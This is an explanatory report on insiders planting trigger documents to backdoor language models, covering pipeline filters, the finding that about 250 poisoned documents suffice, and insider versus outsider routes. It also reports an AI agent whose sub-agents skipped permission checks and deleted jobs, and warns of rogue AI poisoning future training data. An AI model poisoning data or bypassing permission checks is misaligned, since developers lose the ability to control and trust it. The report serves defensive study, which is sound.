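# Insider Planting of Trigger Documents in Language Model Pretraining and Mid-Training Data

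## What is a trigger document, and how does text reach a model?

A trigger document is a training document that someone writes to teach a language model to link a trigger to a behaviour. Suppose an employee who is allowed to add text to a company's training corpus adds a few hundred documents to the several billion already there. Each added document pairs the same rare phrase with the same odd behaviour. The company trains the model, runs its usual tests and finds nothing wrong, because none of the tests contains the phrase. When someone types the phrase months later, the model produces the behaviour.

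The phrase is the trigger, though a topic, a writing style or a situation can also serve as one. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. Adding documents to cause a backdoor is a form of data poisoning, so researchers also call trigger documents poisoned documents. The employee is an insider, which means a person, or an account or AI agent acting with granted access, who can change data or pipeline settings from within.

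Bad data can also harm a model by biasing it or making it less capable. Bias shows up for every user. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on passages that favoured one of two rival companies (Boeing and Airbus were one pair), and the models then favoured that company without any trigger. Damage to capability is broader still, because it makes the model worse at its job in general. Ordinary test questions can expose both problems, but they expose a backdoor only if they happen to include the trigger. The distinction blurs when the trigger is a topic, since a model that praises one carmaker whenever cars come up could be called either biased or backdoored.

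In some of its tests, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) compares a backdoored model's behaviour with the trigger, without it, and with a similar but wrong trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the hidden behaviour appears, so it means little unless the number of samples per test is also reported. If a behaviour appears in 5% of single samples, a test that counts a success when any of ten independent samples shows the behaviour will report about 40%.

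### From web page to corpus

Most training text starts on the open web. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages, holds over 300 billion of them and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Developers then discard most of what they take. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the count after each step for the Allen Institute for AI's family of open models of the same name.

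| Step | Who or what decides whether a document stays | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection and text extraction | Site owners, Common Crawl's crawler, the developer's choice of crawls, the extraction program | 252.6 billion |
| Rule filters | Blocklists; limits on length, symbols and repetition; a language detector | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | A match between two texts' hashes (short digital fingerprints) | 12.8 billion |
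| Near-duplicate removal | A similarity score; the most recently crawled copy stays | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated-passage removal | A search for long passages that recur across the corpus | 9.7 billion |
| Quality scoring and mixing | A classifier's score and the weight given to each topic | 3.15 billion |

At collection, site owners control who may post on a page and whether crawlers may visit. Common Crawl does not include pages behind a login. Extraction then turns the page's code into plain text and removes menus and other clutter, along with some planted text. When Graf and colleagues simulated planting text in public comment sections, 71.9% of the planted comments survived extraction. Text in automated advertisements did not, because it never appears in the part of the page that the extractor reads.

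Deduplication only tests whether one text resembles another. Nothing in it bears on what the text is about.

A quality filter is a rule or classifier that decides which documents enter the corpus. People set the standard by looking at very few documents. For one Chinese corpus, *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) labelled 5,000 samples by hand and trained a language model on those labels. The Olmo 3 classifier learned from sets of questions, answers and chats as examples of good text, and from a 30-gigabyte sample of ordinary web text as the contrast. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, ran three classifiers and kept the highest rating, so a document needs a high rating from only one of them to land in a high tier.

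These classifiers measure whether a page reads like good prose, not whether someone wrote it with bad intent, and the simulation by Graf and colleagues supports this. Of the pages with planted comments, 28.8% passed the rule filters, 40.4% of those passed the language filters and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter, so 5.5% passed all three. Pages with their original comments passed at 7.2%, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. The filters remove most poisoned pages mainly because they remove most pages. Only 3.4% of the sampled pages had a comment section. Over the whole route, an outsider's attempt has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the corpus, while a document that an insider adds after the filters does not have to pass any of these steps.

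Developers also inherit each other's filtering. *OPEN-1B* (2026) used its sources as their publishers had released them, with no new quality filter or further deduplication. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) also kept the publishers' quality filters, but added limits on language and length. It also dropped any document that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark question, which removed 0.4% of its tokens. That check is meant to keep test scores valid, and a trigger document isn't especially likely to fail it.

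The documents that survive go into the data mixture, the list of data sources in a training run with the weight given to each. The developer chooses the weights by experiment. The Olmo 3 team trained many tiny models on different blends of sources and topics, fitted a formula that predicts test scores from the blend, and picked the blend with the best predicted scores. Within each web topic, a document's quality score then determined how often it would appear. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% of documents are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. A document in the pool may therefore be left out of training or appear in it several times.

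All of this is hard to reconstruct afterwards without provenance, a record of where data came from, who changed it and which training run used it. *Think Twice* (2026), the report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a partial version, a sealed release of 806 data files, each with a hash for its provenance. Such a hash can be used to detect changes made after the release was sealed, but not to determine whether a document should have been in the file.

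### From corpus to finished model

Models read text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Pretraining is the first and longest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large corpus. Software joins the documents end to end and cuts them into fixed-length windows (4,096 tokens each for *OPEN-1B*), so a trigger document may share a window with unrelated text. After each batch of windows, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. The learning rate determines how far each step moves them. The model learns from a trigger document in the same way as from any other. If a phrase is always followed by a certain kind of text, predicting that text after the phrase lowers the model's prediction error.

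At this point, engineers watch the average error, and nobody judges individual documents. The K2 Team's monitor checks the average every 30 minutes and rewinds the run to a saved copy if the error jumps. This catches unstable training but wasn't designed to catch a few hundred strange documents.

Mid-training, or annealing, is a later, shorter training stage on a selected data mix, usually run while the learning rate falls. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the term still has no settled meaning, though the task remains next-token prediction. Developers use the stage to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, but they keep some general text in the mix. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) uses this retained general text to distinguish mid-training from continued pretraining. The Japanese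 project described in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) kept half the weight on the pretraining mixture.

The Olmo 3 team used test scores to choose data for its mid-training mix. The team would take about 5 billion tokens from a candidate dataset, blend them with 5 billion tokens of web text, train briefly on the result, and compare the scores with those from web text alone. Promising datasets went on to full-length trial runs. This is a sensible way to find useful data, but a dataset that raises mathematics scores gets in regardless of what else it teaches. It can also affect other teams' models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training a different model on the mix that the Olmo 3 team had published. A later section discusses whether text has more influence at this late stage.

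Post-training turns the model into an assistant or agent. In fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and a grader scores the outcome. Developers choose the examples, the tasks and the graders. They normally don't reuse documents from the pretraining corpus, so a backdoor planted there has to persist in the weights while the model trains on other data.

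### Share of the data, or number of documents?

Current pretraining corpora contain trillions of tokens. The Olmo 3 team drew its pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, from 3.87 billion documents, out of a 9.31-trillion-token pool. Four of the six K2-Horizon models were trained on a 22-trillion-token corpus, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports 20.7 trillion. Mid-training mixes contain 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3, 1.26 trillion for LLM-jp-4, and about 1.9 trillion for the largest K2-Horizon model.

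Poisoning experiments use much less text, and most follow a rule of thumb about how much to use. With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that results are best at about 20 training tokens per parameter (in effect, per weight). Researchers call this ratio compute-optimal, or Chinchilla-optimal after the model in that work. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) includes a small example with 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens. At the same ratio, a model with 13 billion parameters would get 260 billion tokens.

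Commercial models are trained on far more tokens per parameter than the rule prescribes. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) puts GLM-4.5 at about 700 tokens per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at about 650 and Kimi K2 at about 480, counting only the parameters that are active for any one token. Part of the reason is that a developer pays for extra training once but pays to run the model on every token it serves, so a smaller model trained for longer can cost less over its lifetime. A commercial model is therefore trained on far more clean text, relative to its size, than a compute-optimal model in a poisoning experiment.

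How much that dilution helps depends on whether an attack requires a certain poisoning rate (the share of training tokens or documents that are poisoned) or a certain number of poisoned documents. The trigger documents in the main experiment by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The table compares a fixed count of 250 documents with a fixed rate of 0.1%, a figure from earlier work on pretraining poisoning.

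| Training text | Share taken up by 250 trigger documents | Trigger documents needed for a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (compute-optimal for 600 million parameters) | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (compute-optimal for 13 billion parameters) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 5.93 trillion tokens (the Olmo 3 pretraining mix) | 0.000007% | about 3.5 million |

If a attack's success depends on the share of training documents that are planted, large models are harder to attack because they train on more data. The employee in the opening case would need to insert millions of documents. If success depends on the number of planted documents instead, a few hundred may be enough for a model of any size, and a bigger corpus only makes them harder to find. Souly and colleagues found this second pattern in models of up to 13 billion parameters, where 250 documents were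 enough for one simple backdoor. The bottom row of the table is a calculation, not a test result.

The poisoning rate also depends on which training mix the documents end up in. The same 420,000 tokens make up about 0.0004% of the 100-billion-token Olmo 3 mid-training mix, roughly sixty times their share of the pretraining mix. Similar amounts of poison can also give quite different percentages. The lowest rate that Graf and colleagues tested, 0.001% of tokens, is several times the 0.00016% in the table. But their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters and about 40 training tokens per parameter, so that rate amounts to about 520,000 poisoned tokens, not far from 420,000.

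## How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

Until late 2025, researchers studying pretraining poisoning usually poisoned a fixed share of the corpus and tested whether it was enough. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used 0.1% for most of their tests, arguing that an outsider could plausibly poison that much. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that someone could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus that Zhang's team drew on, so tampering with Wikipedia alone could affect up to 0.27% of the corpus.

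Zhang and colleagues trained every model, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. Any change in the share of poisoned data therefore also changed the amount, so these experiments couldn't show which one mattered. Their simplest backdoor, in which the trigger makes the model produce gibberish, still had a clear effect when they lowered the rate to 0.001%, a hundredth of their usual rate. At that rate, the training data contained one million poisoned tokens.

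### The same few hundred documents in 72 models

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how the number of poisoned documents a backdoor needs varies with model and corpus size. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They ran each of the eight combinations of model and corpus size with all three poison counts and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

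The team used the gibberish backdoor. Each poisoned document began with some ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The team chose this backdoor partly because it can be measured right after pretraining, while many others can be measured only after fine-tuning.

To tell gibberish from prose, the team used perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. If a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

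$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

Perplexity is 50 when every token has a probability of 1 in 50, as if each were drawn from 50 equally likely candidates. Random text has a much higher perplexity than fluent text. The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of 50 already meant that the text was visibly damaged.

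No run with 100 documents succeeded. With 250 or 500 documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200. The figures for 250 documents below are approximate because they come from charts in Anthropic's published summary. The last row is a calculation for a corpus of a size that large developers now use.

| Model | Training tokens | Average spacing of 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
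|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | one per 48 million tokens | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | one per 160 million | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | one per 560 million | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | one per billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |
| No model tested | 15 trillion | one per 60 billion | 0.0000028% | unknown |

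The same 420,000 poisoned tokens still worked on the 13-billion-parameter model, which had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one. If anything, the smallest model was the hardest to poison. Its backdoor appeared last and was the weakest, although poison made up the largest share of its data. With 500 documents, the differences mostly vanished, and all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460.

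Perplexity measures how garbled the output is on average, but a high average doesn't show what fraction of triggered prompts went wrong. The headline result therefore doesn't include an attack success rate.

The half-size and double-size corpora are the cleaner test because they vary only the amount of clean text for a given model. For the 600-million-parameter model, perplexity began to climb after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the corpus held 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. For the 2-billion-parameter model, it began to climb after roughly 100 to 200, again at all three corpus sizes.

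The backdoor's effect started to increase in the two largest models after only about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. So 250 was enough, but it isn't necessarily the minimum. For the larger models, the minimum may be only a little above 100, but the team tested nothing between 100 and 250.

In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 250 such documents would make up about one token in 36 million. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the corpus, as previously assumed, they would need nearly nine million documents of the same length. This scale is untested, as the largest corpus in the experiment was about 1/58 the size.

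### A second behaviour, and fine-tuning

Gibberish is easy to teach because the model only has to stop producing coherent text. Souly and colleagues therefore tested a more specific behaviour on Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies available from throughout training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through its original training run and continued pretraining it on data that included some poisoned samples, in which the text switched from English to German after the trigger.

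The experiments tested poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% over 300 training steps. The attack success rate, here the share of triggered generations that switched language, tracked the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. At a lower poisoning rate, the model took longer to see a given number of poisoned samples and saw more clean text in the meantime, but its attack success rate at that point was about the same.

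Packing poisoned samples more densely into training batches did raise the total number needed for the same success rate. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 windows of text, and the team tested batches in which 10%, 25% or 50% of these were poisoned. The team hypothesizes that the model needs a certain number of successive weight updates (one per batch) that contain poison, so 500 copies in one batch would have much less effect than 500 copies spread over 500 batches. In a related test with batches made up entirely of poison, the backdoor was strong after only four updates, which together used over 4,000 samples.

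A few hundred documents scattered through a real corpus would almost never share a batch, so this inefficiency wouldn't arise. Experiments that pack poisoned documents densely can therefore overstate how many scattered documents an attack needs.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, across a wider range of dilution. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success rate.

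They also taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German through the company's fine-tuning service. The backdoor's success rate on single generations passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn the harmful-request backdoor, and lower learning rates also raised the number required.

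The team then searched for formulas that fit these results. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries out many combinations of simple operations and keeps short expressions with small errors. With $n$ for the size of the fine-tuning dataset, $\beta$ for the number of poisoned examples and ASR for the attack success rate, the results were

$$\text{Llama: } \text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}} \qquad \text{GPT-3.5 Turbo: } \text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

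In both formulas, each extra poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a constant factor, and the dataset size matters only through its logarithm. In the Llama formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies the logarithm of $n$ by five thirds. To keep the same success rate, $0.86^{\beta}$ has to fall by that factor, which takes only between three and four more poisoned examples, even though the dataset is a hundred times larger.

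The formula for Pythia leaves out dataset size altogether:

$$\text{Pythia: } \text{ASR} = (4.7 \times 10^{-3})^{0.37^{\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ appears to count fully poisoned batches, since setting $\beta = 4$ gives a success rate of about 90%, in line with the test described above. Reading it as a count of documents would lead to the false conclusion that four documents are enough to backdoor a model.

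Souly and colleagues warn against relying on these equations. Many different functions look alike over the range they tested, and adding or removing a few data points, or allowing the program different operations, can produce another formula. The formulas are also rough. The Llama formula can never exceed 86%, yet one Llama model that the team examined more closely complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. The formulas are a reasonable summary of how little dilution mattered in these tests, but they give no basis for predicting what happens at 15 trillion tokens.

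### Why does dilution matter so little?

Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects offset each other. A larger model trains on more clean text, which dilutes the poison. But larger models also learn more from each example, as Kaplan and colleagues showed for ordinary text in 2020, so a larger model needs fewer poisoned documents to learn the link between trigger and behaviour.

Larger models may offset dilution, but that can't be the whole explanation. If it were, adding clean text to the training data without changing model size should have weakened the backdoor. The added text had no noticeable effect over a fourfold range in pretraining and a hundredfold range in fine-tuning.

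A simpler explanation is that most clean text is irrelevant to the backdoor. The trigger hardly ever occurs in it, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn what should follow the trigger. On this view, size makes large models somewhat easier to poison, but there is little dilution for it to offset. The early climb of the two largest models is consistent with this, although four sizes and one behaviour are weak evidence.

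The best-known evidence on model size comes from Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. One set taught the models to comply with harmful requests, another to be hostile towards a politician, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. After five passes through the data, larger models had picked up more of the bad behaviour in the first two sets, a statistically significant trend (p = 0.001 and 0.022).

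Only the third set contained a backdoor, and its trend was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.129). In Google's Gemma 2 family, the larger versions were probably less susceptible. Excluding Gemma 2 makes the trend for the code backdoor significant in all but the first pass, but this is weak support because it involves dropping a family that runs against the trend after seeing the results. Bowen and colleagues present the backdoor finding as suggestive, which seems right. Besides efficient learning, they offer a second explanation, that safety training may be easier to remove from larger models. This would account for the harmful-request results but not the political ones.

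Other work mostly agrees. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned samples on models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters, and the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the planted errors as the smallest one. But in a second experiment, which aimed to make models worse at unrelated tasks, the largest model was the least affected. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), poisoning shifted attitudes towards more of 30 public figures in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 than in the 12- or 4-billion-parameter versions, so whatever protected the larger Gemma 2 models doesn't seem to protect the larger Gemma 3 models.

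None of this covers damage to a model's general quality, and there the share of bad data does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained small language models with a varying fraction $\varepsilon$ of corrupted tokens and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of matched clean models. The relative increase roughly followed a power law,

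$$\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where the constants $C$ and $a$ shifted with model size and over the course of training. They measured no backdoors. The contrast makes sense if clean text is what competes with the corruption. Corrupted tokens of this kind affect the predictions that clean text also trains, whereas a backdoor concerns a trigger that clean text almost never mentions.

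### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on poisoned examples that had almost no effect alone but produced a working backdoor when combined with clean examples.

In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with one particular name. The lists contain no German. Another copy of the same model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72% of prompts with the name and to none of the prompts without it. A later section discusses this surprising transfer of a trait through unrelated data.

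More training doesn't explain the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still gave 0%, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists gave at most 4%. The effect also doesn't depend on a trait hidden in numbers. In another test, 600 answers giving obsolete names for birds made models take on a nineteenth-century persona in at most 10% of responses to the trigger name. Adding 20,000 answers that gave current bird names to users with other names raised this to 72% in one model and 77% in another.

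The proposed explanation starts from an ambiguity in the poison. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continue a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so the model can't tell which of them goes with German, and it mostly settles on the task. Clean lists show the same task without any German, which leaves the name as the thing that predicts it. Clarke and colleagues put this into a small regression model:

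$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $L$ is the fraction of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger in ordinary conversation, $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly the original model's behaviour limits what it learns about the task and the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values ($a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$) and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated, $q$ is 0 and $L$ stays at 3%.

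The experiments roughly support this. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers made the German responses disappear. The backdoor also required a minimum amount of poison. With 100,000 clean lists, one model needed about 500 poisoned ones for the backdoor to form.

It's unclear whether this happens in pretraining, which Clarke and colleagues didn't test. They used models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and a small image classifier. They found that more clean data weakens the backdoor again once the poisoning rate is so low that the average batch holds less than one poisoned example. Pretraining attacks are far below that point. With 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens and batches the size of Pythia's, only about one batch in 500 would contain any poison. So the effect probably doesn't explain why dilution mattered so little in Souly and colleagues'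 experiments.

The finding still matters to people who inspect data. A natural way to vet a suspicious file is to fine-tune a small model on it and look for odd behaviour. In these experiments, that check would have found nothing, even though the same file would have produced a backdoor as part of a larger dataset.

### How far does the number 250 reach?

The finding that the number of poisoned documents needed does not depend on corpus size has held up better than the number itself. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found, in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, that whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded.

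More complex behaviour seems to require more poisoned documents in pretraining too. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found that backdoors in code, and backdoors that bypass safety training, are harder to achieve than ones that produce gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that 250 documents produced no harmful agent commands in models of any size tested, and that producing them reliably took far more poisoned data. A defender who plans around 250 documents is therefore planning for the simplest attack. Backdoors more useful to an attacker require more documents, and how many is mostly unknown.

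Documents can also vary in length, but the poisoned documents in the main runs were all of similar length, so the runs can't separate the effect of the number of documents from that of the number of poisoned tokens. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who is sure of getting one page into a corpus could make that page longer. Given the Pythia results, whether one very long document could replace hundreds of short ones probably depends on how the training program splits it and how many separate batches the pieces end up in.

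The third limit is the amount of training. No model in the main experiment was trained on more than 40 tokens per parameter, and only the two smaller sizes reached that level, whereas commercial models are trained on several hundred. Training a model of a given size for longer adds clean text without making the model better at learning from rare examples, so the offset that Souly and colleagues propose is absent. The fixed-size runs suggest that this may not matter, but the amount of training data in them varies only by a factor of four.

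Forgetting is the most concrete reason to doubt that the required number of poisoned documents stays constant as the corpus grows. After Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, they continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 batches, or about 3.6 billion tokens, and the success rate slowly fell. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average gap between poisoned documents was about a billion tokens, short enough for each document to build on the last. With 250 documents in 15 trillion tokens, the average gap would be 60 billion tokens. If a model forgets most of what it learned from one poisoned document before it sees the next, the required number would start to rise with corpus size. The published runs can't rule this out or show where the rise would begin.

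## What can an insider do that an outsider cannot?

An attacker has to get documents into the training data, whether a backdoor takes 250 of them or many thousands. An outsider can only put text where a crawler might find it and hope that the developer keeps it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this "spray and pray".

One such route is posting text in public comment sections. Graf and colleagues estimate that this succeeds on about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tries. As described earlier, 3.4% of pages have comments, 71.9% of planted comments survive extraction, and 5.5% of those pass the filters. An attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus therefore has to try roughly 190,000 pages.

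About 97% of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker skips them. On the rest, a comment has about a 4% chance of being included, so 250 inclusions would take about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could manage that volume.

In other ways, the estimate probably overstates what the attacker could achieve. The team posted nothing on live sites, to avoid harming anyone, so its count includes pages whose servers might block bots. It also tested only one set of filters, the open one used for Olmo 3. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, far shorter than the trigger documents of Souly and colleagues. If success depends on the number of poisoned tokens, the attacker would need over thirty times as many comments.

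The comments were also fluent questions and answers. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues simulated this, the rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of the persuasive claims. So 190,000 is a rough estimate of how many pages it takes to get text into the training data, and a working backdoor may take many more.

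Outsiders have sometimes had better odds of getting planted data into a training set because they could target sources that developers were known to use. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues described two ways to do this. The first used image datasets that were distributed as lists of web addresses, so each developer had to download the contents separately. When a domain on the list expired, anyone could buy it and serve different content to later downloaders. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large datasets in 2022. The second used Wikipedia's predictable schedule for publishing snapshots of its text. An edit made just before a snapshot stays in it, even if volunteers undo the edit minutes later.

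Both methods give an outsider some control over inclusion and timing, but only for particular sources. Wikipedia makes up just 0.067% of the documents in the corpus used to train Olmo 3.

### What access changes

An insider who adds documents after the last filter avoids all the losses in Graf and colleagues' calculation. The insider may also be able to control when and how often the model trains on the documents.

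| | Outsider posting on the web | Insider with access to the data pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | About 0.13% of pages tried, or 4% of pages with comments | Close to certain for documents added to the final training data |
| Place in training | Depends on crawl dates and on which data the developer picks for each stage | Can choose the stage, if the access extends to it |
| Repetition | Can post copies, but deduplication may remove them and the developer sets the weights | Can add copies after deduplication or raise the weight of a source |
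| Knowledge of the filters | Limited to what the developer publishes | Can read the developer's own filters |

Few insiders have all of these abilities. A worker at a data vendor may write the documents in one dataset but have no control over how often the model sees it. An engineer who edits the data mixture can raise that dataset's weight without writing any of its documents. Documents that an insider adds to the wider pool may be left out of the final mix.

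Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an outsider must supply a thousand times as much of it, or 250,000 documents instead of 250. An insider who adds documents after filtering still needs only 250.

An insider who can't write to the filtered data can still study the filters and phrase documents to pass them. This knowledge gives an insider less advantage over outsiders when the developer is open. The Olmo team publishes its data sources and filtering tools, and Graf and colleagues assume that any outsider can run such tools.

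Insider knowledge can also help someone who plants text from outside. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack in 2028 in which spies steal pretraining engineers' logins, work out what the company's filters let through, and plant suitable text in public code repositories. The company collects this text along with other public code, so its records show no unauthorised change to the data.

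### Who counts as an insider?

The usual definition of an insider threat doesn't require malice. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites the US National Insider Threat Task Force's definition, which covers people who use authorised access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". An engineer who imports a poisoned public dataset in good faith therefore counts. This mistake would be easy to make. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, calls it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the outside data and models it uses.

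Banerjee and Aarne count foreign recruits, people with ideological motives and people with personal grievances as deliberate insiders. They worry about both senior and junior staff. Executives can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need, while junior researchers and engineers handle the data directly and attract less attention. They rate insider attacks as moderately likely and attacks by states as the most likely, though the two overlap when a state recruits an employee.

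Contractors and data vendors supply training text as part of their job. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that the data for its Claude 4 models included non-public data from third parties and data from labelling services and paid contractors.

A developer may know little about these people. According to The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 of them had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and the vendors did the vetting. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which they used to run models outside their assigned work. They misused models, not training data, and developers normally use human feedback in post-training. But when vendors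 do the vetting, someone can gain inside access without the developer checking who they are.

A stolen account gives an attacker the same permissions as its owner. It also means that the logs point to the wrong person.

AI agents are the newest kind of insider. The Next Web reports that Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production codebases. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, warn that a rogue AI could poison the synthetic pretraining data it helps to produce, or corrupt the training code. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists poisoning the training data of future models as a pathway to harm. Both describe risks rather than incidents, but one real incident bears on whether anyone would notice such poisoning. The security blog ai.rud.is recounts in *Anthropic's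 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, probably by mistake. The company found out because of the deletion, and an agent that added a few hundred documents would cause no such disruption. Pistillo and colleagues add that most official definitions describe an insider as a person, so existing insider-risk programmes may not cover agents.

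### Two real cases

The best-known accusation of insider sabotage in AI training concerns ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. In October 2024, ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research project's model. It said its commercial models were unaffected and that online rumours had greatly exaggerated the damage. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

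Most of the public account comes from ByteDance, which is a party to the dispute. If the account is right, a very junior person had enough access to disrupt training at a large developer. However, ByteDance alleged that this person interfered with training jobs, not that they planted a hidden behaviour through documents.

The other case involves planted text but no insider. Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that "Pliny the Liberator", a pseudonymous security researcher, backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025. By their account, Pliny placed text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained on it, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules.

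The claim is plausible, but the evidence is much weaker than that wording suggests. The only cited source is an article co-written by Pliny, who claims to have planted the text. To confirm it, researchers would need to show that the text was in DeepSeek's training data and, ideally, compare R1 with a version trained without it. Otherwise, R1 may simply have been easy to jailbreak, or may have learned the jailbreak from similar text elsewhere.

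### Risks to the insider, and how ready developers are

An insider also runs risks that most outsiders don't. Someone posting comments can use throwaway accounts from another country, but an employee has to log in, and any system that records changes to the data will link the new documents to an account. Documents added after the filters also have no counterpart in the original crawl, so comparing the final dataset with the crawl could expose them.

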